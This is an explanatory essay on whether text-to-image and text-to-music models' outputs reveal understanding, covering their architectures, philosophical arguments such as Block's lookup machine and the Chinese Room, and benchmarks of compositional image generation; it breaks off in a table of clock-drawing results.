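# Whether Generative Outputs Reveal Understanding in Multimodal Models

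## How a model turns a concept in words into a picture or music

Text-to-image and text-to-music models take a written request (the prompt) and produce a picture or a recording to match it. Text, images, video, speech and music are different *modalities*, or forms of information, so these models receive a concept in one modality and produce output in another. Often the prompt names what the user wants, but it can also describe the thing without naming it. For example, a user types "a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day", and the system draws a carnation.

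*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to describe what an ideal model would do. The model would first deduce "carnation" from its knowledge of the world, and that word would then serve as a clear instruction for the part of the system that draws. But a picture of a carnation doesn't show where the step from description to flower took place, or whether it took place at all. What recognised the concept, if anything did, depends on what happens between the prompt and the picture, and this differs a good deal from one system to the next.

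### A text encoder that steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that makes an image or sound by removing noise in steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-source image generator.

Their training starts with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and rebuilds the picture from it. The training procedure adds random noise ε to the latent z. A step number t fixes how much noise, and the result is zₜ. A denoising network f then receives the noisy latent, the step number and a coded form c of the picture's caption, and it has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the average of this squared error:

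‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. The second half of the autoencoder then turns the cleaned latent into pixels.

The coded caption comes from a text encoder. This network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors reach the denoising network through an operation called cross-attention:

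softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each location in the unfinished picture has a query, which is one row of Q. Each text token has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), and d is the length of a key. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value is added to that location. This repeats at every denoising step, so the text affects the picture until the end.

The training objective contains no term for meaning. A caption helps only by making the noise easier to predict, and the objective does not specify how much a network has to learn about carnations to benefit from a caption that mentions them.

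Who trained the text encoder, and on what, also matters. Rombach and colleagues trained theirs together with the denoising network. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, allows for either this approach or training the encoder first and then freezing it. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that frozen encoders have become usual. They also describe a steady growth in the encoders: early systems relied on CLIP (explained below), Imagen used a large language model called T5, and the recent FLUX.2 uses general-purpose language models such as Mistral and Qwen.

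An encoder of that last sort learnt from enormous amounts of text, some of it presumably about Mother's Day. Its vectors for the prompt may already carry information about carnations before the image model starts removing noise, in which case most of the recognising happened in a network that has never produced a picture. But Spingarn and colleagues caution that information in the text vectors affects the picture only if the image model uses it.

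### CLIP and its shared vector space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) measures how well a text and an image match, but it doesn't generate images. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They found the pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries.

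CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both end in vectors of the same length. The similarity of an image vector I and a text vector T is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(I, T) = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1. In training, the two encoders receive a batch of N images and their N texts. Of the N² possible pairings, N are real. Training raises the cosine for the real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N wrong ones. In effect, the model learns to pick which of the N texts came with each image, and which of the N images came with each text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong pairings.

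After this training, a photograph of a carnation and the words "a photo of a carnation" should lie close together in one vector space. The model can then sort pictures into categories without further training by encoding each category's name as text, encoding the picture, and choosing the name nearest to the picture.

Nearness in CLIP's shared space reflects which texts and images went together on the internet, which doesn't guarantee a shared concept. If many photographs with "Mother's Day" in the caption show carnations, the phrase and the flower can end up close together without anything resembling a deduction. CLIP is also weak on relations between things. Spingarn and colleagues review work that found it largely insensitive to word order, so it may barely distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour, because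 a bag holds words without keeping their order.

Researchers also often use CLIP's similarity score to grade whether a generated picture matches its prompt. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *WISE* that CLIP is too coarse to judge pictures generated from their benchmark's 1,000 prompts, which mostly describe their subject without naming it (for example, "Einstein's favorite musical instrument"). If CLIP also steers the generator, an error that it can't detect could go uncorrected during generation and then be missed in grading.

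### Language models that emit image or audio tokens

A language model writes autoregressively, which means it predicts each token from all the tokens before it. It can produce pictures the same way if its vocabulary includes tokens that stand for parts of an image. Another network compresses each training picture into a sequence of these image tokens, drawn from a fixed list. The language model learns to continue a caption with the right image tokens, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

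*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) describes two open unified multimodal models, each of which answers questions in text and also produces images. Janus-Pro produces image codes one after another, while Harmon produces continuous vectors and fills in the missing parts of a picture over several rounds. OpenAI moved to a unified model for image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025. In the system card for the new feature, OpenAI (2025) contrasted its older DALL·E, a diffusion model, with image generation in GPT-4o, which is autoregressive and part of the model itself.

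Models described as "unified" are built in different ways. Qwen-Image uses a language model's last internal state to guide a separate diffusion generator. BLIP3-o uses extra learned queries to extract the guiding information from the language model. BAGEL generates both text and images inside one transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Niu, Jin and colleagues call the first two designs shallow fusion and BAGEL's deep fusion.

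A unified model that can name in text the flower people give on Mother's Day doesn't necessarily draw on the same knowledge when it makes a picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that the image generator "can use everything it knows". That may be right for some systems and some facts, but it doesn't follow from the architecture. Suppose a system is asked to draw the Mother's Day flower and produces a daffodil. Niu, Jin and colleagues point out that the model might lack the fact about carnations, or might have the relevant facts and fail to deduce the answer from them. The language side might also have the answer in a form that the generating side can't use. One bad picture doesn't show which of these happened, so a failure is as hard to interpret as a success.

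### A language model that rewrites the request

Many commercial systems use a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or changes the user's request before it reaches the generator. The generator receives only the new version. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that when a program calls its image tool, the main language model automatically revises the prompt. In the example given, the original prompt asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves it unclear who has the scarf. The revised prompt gives it to the otter, adds that both animals are cute and friendly, and asks for a warm style. So the language model resolved the ambiguity, and the image model only had to follow a clearer instruction.

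The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a rewriter trained to expand short image requests into detailed prompts. To create the training data, a language model takes detailed image descriptions, removes details of lighting, layout or background, and makes the wording more casual, like something a user might type. The rewriter learns to turn these short versions back into the long ones. Further training rewards it when its prompts lead a frozen image generator to produce better pictures. In the full system, a frozen vision-language model also encodes the text for the diffusion model that draws the image, so two language-trained networks process the request before drawing begins.

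This design makes a big difference for the carnation. Niu, Ning and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify the WISE prompts, so that "The plant often gifted on Mother's Day" became "Carnation". Rewriting prompts this way raised the scores of nearly every model they tried. A generator that receives the word "carnation" needs to have learned what carnations look like, but nothing about Mother's Day.

### Style text and lyrics in music generators

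Music generators apply the same methods to sound. A CD-quality recording holds 44,100 numbers per second per channel, far too many to predict one by one, so these systems compress the audio first. *How AI Music Works* (Stewart, 2026) describes Meta's EnCodec, which turns audio into tokens that each represent a tiny fragment of sound. It uses several lists of fragments in succession, each capturing detail that the previous one left out.

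Meta's MusicGen predicts audio tokens one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Other systems use diffusion, often on a compressed form of the audio. Stewart thinks the commercial service Suno combines the two methods, although the company keeps the details private. Users guide both kinds of system by describing a style, such as "upbeat jazz piano with brushed drums". MusicGen can also follow a melody supplied by the user.

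Song generators may also accept lyrics as a separate text. If someone asks for a song about homesickness and the lyrics mention a far-off home, a listener can get the concept from the words alone, and the music might have contributed nothing. Pictures mostly don't have this problem. An instrumental piece generated from the same style text would be better evidence about the music generator, but harder for listeners to judge.

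### What "it understands" can mean

Someone who says that a model understands a concept may be making any of four claims, and people often switch between these claims when they argue about generated pictures.

The weakest claim is that the output fits the prompt. It concerns one picture, and a person can check it by looking, but the check still needs a standard. Many people give roses or tulips on Mother's Day, so a picture of tulips is wrong only if whoever wrote the test set "carnation" as the answer.

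A stronger claim is that the model can identify the concept in new cases. This is called cross-modal recognition when the concept is given in one modality and the model identifies it in another. A single picture of a carnation can't establish it. The model would have to produce carnations from wordings that didn't occur in its training, and stop producing them when the description no longer fits, as with "a flower that nobody gives on Mother's Day".

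A model might also be able to use the concept in other tasks, such as picking the carnations out of a photograph of a mixed bouquet or answering a question about when people buy them. Benchmark designers use "understanding" to mean giving correct text answers about an image or a question, and "generation" to mean making images. Their sense of "understanding" is narrower than the ordinary one, and a unified model can pass an understanding task without its image generator having any access to the answer.

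The last claim is that the model understands in the full sense that people do. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, and sceptics usually have this sense in mind when they deny that models understand. Stewart writes that MusicGen "doesn't understand jazz or piano" and has only learnt statistical relationships between audio tokens and descriptions. He is comparing it with a musician who understands harmony and rhythm, so his point is about the full sense. It leaves open whether MusicGen could identify jazz from an unfamiliar description, for which statistical relationships might be enough.

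### Rival explanations of a fitting output

Suppose, then, that the carnation appears and it plainly fits. Recognition by the generator is one explanation. There are four others to rule out.

The system may have memorised a pairing between a particular prompt and a particular output that doesn't extend to new cases. If the training data included this very phrase next to a picture of carnations, the model could reproduce the picture without understanding what the phrase describes. This possibility is realistic, since Aerni and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered training images from Stable Diffusion. Niu, Jin and colleagues also give memorisation as a reason to distrust success on public test prompts.

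Loose association is harder to distinguish from understanding. The words "flower" and "Mother's Day" each pull the output towards whatever tends to appear with them, regardless of the relation between them. Niu, Jin and colleagues describe this as a shallow mapping from words to pixels. Unlike a memorised pairing, an association extends to new prompts that contain similar words. It fails when the words stay but the relation changes, as in a prompt for the flower that nobody gives on Mother's Day. A person's knowledge about carnations and Mother's Day also seems to be an association, picked up from shop windows and greeting cards. But people can also use the relation, so they would draw some other flower if the prompt said "nobody".

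A component other than the image generator may have identified the flower. Most obviously, a prompt rewriter could have replaced the description with the flower's name. A text encoder could do something similar, though less visibly, by passing on vectors that already favour carnations. It might then be fair to say that the system recognised the concept, but false to say that the image generator did. Outsiders can often test only the whole product, so it is difficult for them to tell whether the generator itself recognised the concept.

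The viewer or listener may also supply the meaning. If a picture shows a ruffled pink bloom that could be a carnation or a peony, someone who has just read a prompt asking for a carnation will probably see a carnation. This effect should be weak for a clear picture of a common object and much stronger for music. A slow piano piece in a minor key could pass for grief, homesickness or a rainy afternoon, depending on which the listener has been told to expect.

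## Why a correct output may not show understanding

### A machine that looks everything up

A model can give the right output from a memorised pairing without recognising anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in which programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation where one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the questioner answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up.

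This machine would answer anything sensibly, yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmer who thought of them. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. That processing doesn't have to resemble ours, and Block was willing to call Martians with a very different psychology intelligent. He claimed only that some ways of producing good answers, such as looking them up, don't count as intelligent.

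The obvious objection is that the machine's list of conversations would be too long to store. Block cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The list would then need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to answer sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be impossible, even in principle. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding the condition that the system must avoid an explosion of search. Block answered that this conceded his point, since it is a condition on the system's inner processing.

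But size does matter when judging a real image generator rather than defining a word. By Block's rough figure, a table with one picture for each meaningful 20-word prompt would need 10¹⁵ entries, 2.5 million times the number of image-text pairs in CLIP's training set. A generator couldn't plausibly have stored a picture for every such prompt. Success on a wide range of unusual prompts would therefore be evidence against a lookup table, but success on a few popular prompts wouldn't, because a table could easily hold pictures for those.

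Block also described a smaller machine that better matches the worry about real systems. It combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines. Weizenbaum's program searched for ranked keywords, so it answered "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock reply about fathers. People still confided in it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

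Another of Block's examples applies to the prompt rewriter. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. In much the same way, when a language model rewrites a prompt about Mother's Day and sends an image generator the word "carnation", the resulting picture of a carnation is no evidence that the generator knows about Mother's Day.

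### The Chinese Room

Block allowed that some programs could understand, but the philosopher John Searle rejected this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching one batch with another. By following the rules, he passes out Chinese answers to Chinese questions. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* separates two conclusions Searle drew. The narrow one is that running a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding. The broader one is that human minds aren't computational systems and must result from biological processes.

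The best-known answer is the systems reply. According to *Chinese Room Argument* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply holds that the thought experiment draws attention to the wrong agent. The man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese. In a passage that The New York Review of Books printed during a later exchange, Searle scoffed that it was hard to imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could believe that a man plus "bits of paper" understands what the man doesn't. He also argued that if the man memorised the rules, the whole system would be inside him and he would still know no Chinese.

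Both sides rely heavily on intuition. Block reports an example from William Lycan that supports the opposite intuition. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, you would see only other molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that this was part of an experience. Yet the person does have experiences, so observing a system from among its parts can be misleading.

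Searle's Chinese room argument also applies to pictures. Suppose the rules tell the man in the room which coloured squares to fill in, and the squares form a carnation. He might recognise the flower when he finished, but he still wouldn't know that anyone had asked for it. If Searle is right, this holds for every program and every output. His argument is about understanding in the full sense, and it doesn't help distinguish a generator that memorised one prompt from one that can handle a thousand new ones.

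### Words without the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the link between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.

"Climbing towards NLU" presents a thought experiment in which an octopus taps the underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It becomes very good at predicting their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't send a useful answer because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

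Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss the same difficulty, which goes back to Stevan Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more symbols. Connecting representations to the world is called grounding, and they distinguish five kinds that people often confuse: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They argue that the problem is about referential grounding, in which an internal state refers to something in the world. They think a suitable causal history can provide this grounding, and that some language models have one, particularly those fine-tuned on people's judgements of their answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a later version of the argument, in which training selects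 internal states for what they do. A state can thereby acquire the function of representing carnations, and it is then in error when a peony activates it.

Training on pictures as well as words doesn't necessarily exempt text-to-image models from Bender and Koller's argument, though the argument applies most directly to a text encoder that has only processed text. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that training on several modalities is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A picture reaches the network as numbers, just as a caption does, so adding pictures doesn't automatically connect anything in the network to real flowers. They also say they are not trying to show that models understand. Grounding may be a step towards understanding, but it probably isn't enough for it.

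### What goes on inside

If Block is right that the processing matters, it makes sense to examine it, as Beckmann and Queloz do for language models. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and they describe three levels of it.

At the level of concepts, a network uses one internal feature to represent a thing in the many ways it can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also takes images, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active for descriptions in several languages and for pictures. At the next level, a network connects features into facts and tracks changes. A small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone could name legal moves in games unlike those in its training data. Probes, which read a network's internal activity, and interventions, which alter it, indicated that the network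 tracked the board and used this to choose moves.

The third level is grasping a principle. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. So 55 + 71 makes 126, which becomes 13. The full lookup table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, few enough to memorise. At first the network memorised the sums it was trained on and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

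By then it had a method. It treated each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles with a standard formula from trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The network scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It combined the scores from several values of k because a single curve is too flat near its peak to separate 13 from 12 or 14.

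The network got its training sums right both before and after the change, so only sums it hadn't seen before could show whether it was recalling answers or calculating them.

This was a one-layer network with a single task, and it learned the method only when training also penalised large weights. A network that has learned a method may not always use it. The Othello network seemed to switch to shortcuts near the end of a game, when few moves were left. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one model can contain both kinds of mechanism, so the useful question is which of them handles a given task. This evidence would not satisfy Searle, who denied that running the right program is ever enough for understanding, but it is good evidence against the view that a network trained on prediction can only be a large lookup table.

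### Tests made for people

Most people who judge a model's picture cannot inspect the network that made it, so they rely on a few prompts, much as a teacher relies on a few exam questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for students and when it would work for models.

They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S that only a person with the correct interpretation can get right:

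if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for a definition exposes the mistake. A keystone is also a valid test of models if every interpretation a model can have (F_l) is also one a person can have (F_h). If models can go wrong in ways that people never do, a model could pass the keystone and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

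One study tested whether seven language models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. The models also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong when judging whether an example fit the concept. The study reports this failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme and then recognised that they didn't.

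One weakness is that people might fail some of these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but human scores on the same tasks would be more convincing. The models are also old now, though newer ones have odd lapses too. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered technical definitions, often by deleting a part, and 69 of the faulty definitions were accepted by every model. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted one about loading pages into computer memory that omitted the condition that pages load only when something refers to them, even though its own reasoning included that condition.

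The argument also applies to pictures. A person who reads "a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day" and draws a carnation has almost certainly worked out which flower it is, because people have few other ways to arrive at that drawing. An image generator has several other ways to produce one, and it could draw an excellent carnation yet be unable to answer simple questions about it. Researchers call this mismatch the Generative AI Paradox.

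### When a failure is only bad drawing

Opus 4.6 plainly had the missing condition and still gave the wrong verdict. Linguists would call this a failure of performance (what someone does on a given occasion) rather than competence (what they know). Block discusses Noam Chomsky's version of the distinction, in which people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although boredom, distraction and limited memory interfere.

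The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a person and a machine may perform differently on a test because of limits unrelated to what they know, and that a fair comparison has to allow for those limits. Drawing skill is one such limit. Many people who ride a bicycle every day couldn't draw one that would work, but we don't conclude from this that they don't know what a bicycle is.

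When a generator answers the Mother's Day prompt with a shapeless pink blob, it may have failed only at the drawing. A simple check is to ask for "a carnation" by name. A good carnation would make the first failure stronger evidence that the model didn't link the flower to Mother's Day, while another blob would mean the first failure is very little evidence of that. Without a check like this, anyone could excuse any failure by claiming the model has a competence it never shows.

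### How much one picture should change a belief

Bayes' rule can put rough numbers on this, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose that someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that an image generator has a certain concept. Let p be the chance that it produces a fitting picture if it has the concept, and q the chance if it doesn't. Because the starting odds are even, the probability that it has the concept is p / (p + q) after a success and (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − q)) after a failure.

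| Prompt | p (has the concept) | q (lacks it) | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| New | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

With the common prompt, memory or loose association will usually produce a fitting picture, so a success barely raises the belief that the generator has the concept. A new prompt is harder even for a generator that has the concept, so p drops to 0.6. But q, the chance of success without the concept, drops much further, and a success now raises the belief to 0.86. Reaching 0.86 with common prompts would take 16 independent successes, and the successes probably aren't independent, since a generator that memorised one popular pairing is likely to have memorised others.

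Failure on the new prompt lowers the belief only to 0.31, since a generator with the concept would still fail this prompt 40% of the time, perhaps because the scene is hard to draw. If earlier tests had shown that the generator draws such scenes well, p might be 0.95, and the same failure would lower the belief to about 0.05.

New prompts therefore provide most of the evidence, as long as q is low. If the product contains a prompt rewriter that can work out the answer by itself, a generator without the concept might succeed half the time. With q at 0.5, a success on the new prompt raises the belief only to 0.55.

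## Pictures made from unusual descriptions

One way to rule out a memorised pairing is to ask for a picture of something that the training data probably doesn't contain. OpenAI did this in January 2021 with the first version of DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter variant of the language model GPT-3 that continued a caption with image tokens. According to an MIT Technology Review passage in Neatorama's *The Future Of AI Lies In An Avocado Armchair* (2021), the researchers chose captions for objects they thought the model wouldn't have seen. DALL-E's best-known pictures came from a request for an armchair shaped like an avocado. The television station KTVZ described chairs that looked like halved avocados, with a pillow for the pit.

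Some people drew large conclusions from these pictures. OpenAI's announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), claimed that the model could combine unrelated ideas into objects "unlikely to exist in the real world". The Next Web's *Here's how OpenAI's magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) went further and said the model could "understand and render" space, time and logic.

The armchairs are decent evidence that DALL-E wasn't reproducing a stored picture, provided that there were no avocado armchairs in the training data. They are weaker evidence against loose association. A model that used only the words "avocado" and "armchair", ignoring how the caption related them, could produce much the same chair, because an avocado in the shape of an armchair would look about the same as an armchair in the shape of an avocado. Wording matters more for another of OpenAI's examples, a hedgehog with a red hat,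 yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. OpenAI admitted that DALL-E tended to mix up the colours as the number of objects grew, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures.

### Simple relations in DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 followed in 2022, and its pictures looked far better. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested whether it could also show how two things relate. They used 15 relations that psychologists and linguists regard as basic. Eight were physical (in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over and tied to), and seven involved an agent (pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping and hindering). For each relation, they made five prompts, such as "a teacup under a cylinder", by drawing at random from six objects and six agents, with a few restrictions.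 They kept the first 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all, and 169 people picked out the ones that matched their prompts.

On average, people accepted only 22.2% of the images, with 28.4% for relations involving an agent and 16.9% for physical ones. Touching had the highest rate, at 42%, but results varied widely between prompts, with 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The results of a system with a general concept of touching shouldn't depend so heavily on who is touching what. Conwell and Ullman suspected that the child and bowl prompt did well because the training data contained many children with bowls. Also testing "a monkey and an iguana" would have shown whether DALL-E 2 could draw the two animals together at all.

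They also noted that DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. The comparison isn't clean, because the preposition changes along with the order and a cup balanced on a spoon is awkward to draw. Still, it shows why an ordinary success can mislead, since someone who had seen only the spoons in cups would probably have concluded that the model understood what "in" means.

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 harder prompts and looked at ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one completely correct image, but none produced ten. One prompt had a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relations right. None of the pictures for "An old man is talking to his parents"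 showed two people older than the man. The model did draw a maple tree in a New England January without leaves, though the prompt hadn't mentioned leaves. Marcus and colleagues designed the prompts to hit weaknesses they suspected, so the results don't estimate how often the model failed in normal use.

### How automatic judges score a picture

Asking 169 people about every new model is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use other models to score the pictures. GenEval, from 2023, is one of the most popular and has 553 short prompts about single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts of two to four, and positions. An object detector trained on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, finds and outlines the objects in the generated picture. A program then checks positions by comparing the coordinates of the boxes around the objects. For colour, the program blanks out the background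 and uses CLIP to pick the best-fitting colour.

Some of GenEval's rules are crude. If a suitcase is under a table, the two boxes overlap so much that GenEval would probably mark a correct picture wrong. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements for *GenEval 2* to see how much such errors matter. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which came out before GenEval, scored 44.8% automatically and 42.5% with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model from 2025, scored 75.4% automatically and 93.1% with people. Generators had improved and their pictures had changed, while the detector and CLIP stayed the same. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar check, in which GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 images that GenEval had failed to be correct. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge, but the human scores for Gemini likewise suggest that GenEval fails many correct pictures.

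T2I-CompBench is broader. Its expanded version has 8,000 prompts, 2,400 of them for testing, on colour, shape, texture, number, spatial and other relations, and complex scenes. *T2I-CompBench++* (2023) explains that the prompts mix familiar and unfamiliar combinations so that a model can't do well by memorising. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024), a question-answering model called BLIP-VQA judges colours, shapes and textures. Actions and complex scenes can be scored in several ways, including with CLIP's similarity score. CLIP is a poor choice for judging relations because it has trouble with word order. Conwell and Ullman compared CLIP's scores with people's judgements over their 75 prompts and found a rank correlation of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

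Kamath and colleagues built a successor, GenEval 2, which splits each of its 800 prompts into "atoms". "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. A vision-language model answers one question about each atom. If pₖ is the probability that it gives to the correct answer for atom k, and the prompt has K atoms, the score for the whole prompt is the geometric mean:

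score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_K)^(1/K)

A single failure lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, but the measure is still lenient. If four of the five probabilities are 0.95 and the one for jumping is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.77 and the geometric mean is 0.53, though a person would call the picture wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image accordingly scored 44.6 on this measure, while people found that it got 31.0% of the prompts completely right.

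A benchmark can also replace some of the judge's opinions with measurements. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses prompts such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. Its system draws a line along the needle and an outline around the sun, uses a vision-language model to check whether the drawing is accurate, and then runs a short program to check whether the line meets the outline. If the system can't place them after several attempts, it leaves the task out of the score.

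### What newer models get right

Many of the failures reported in 2022 have since disappeared. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's test with DALL-E 3. They had to reword 25 of the prompts to meet OpenAI's content rules, and they made sure that no language model revised the prompts before they reached the generator. People's agreement that the images matched the prompts rose for every relation. It averaged over 80% for "in", "on" and "near", compared with less than 40% for DALL-E 2.

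GenEval's simple requests are now nearly solved. Human judges gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 96.7% with rewritten prompts. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) treats GenEval as a legacy test whose rankings can differ a lot from people's preferences.

Longer requests are harder. In Kamath and colleagues' human study on GenEval 2, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of that gap follows from the number of atoms in each prompt. The prompts are evenly divided among lengths of three to ten atoms, and a model that got each atom right 85.3% of the time, independently, would complete about 38% of them. So the low score doesn't by itself show a special difficulty with combining things. The pattern of errors is more informative. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60%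 of the time, and the leading models as a group were weak on counting and on verbs such as "chasing".

Some of this has probably improved since. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev, an open model, scores at least 0.95 on 18.8% of GenEval 2's prompts without extra training. But it is still easy to write prompts that the newest systems fail. Hu and colleagues collected 801 prompts, aiming for the hardest they could get. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, satisfied every hard constraint in 23.9% of the tasks they could score. It did slightly better, at 27.8%, on prompts that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% overall, or 33.0% when a language model rewrote its prompts.

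### Requests that go against a habit

Some prompts describe an ordinary object in a state that photographs rarely show. People usually photograph wine glasses partly full, so a prompt for one filled to the brim conflicts with nearly every wine glass in the training data. Similarly, advertisers have set watches to ten past ten for decades. These prompts are useful because the objects are easy to draw. A generator that can draw a watch at 10:10 should also be able to draw the shapes needed for 2:35, so a failure is hard to blame on poor drawing ability.

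*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) mentions the wine glass as a well-known example but measures clocks, which can be checked by the angles of their two hands. Cazzaniga, an independent researcher, tested 52 image models through a commercial platform in October 2026. Every picture had to contain three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. He then asked the 20 most current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in different ways.

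| What the prompt gave | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No time | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% |
| Hand positions in words and a drawn dial | 75% | 2% |

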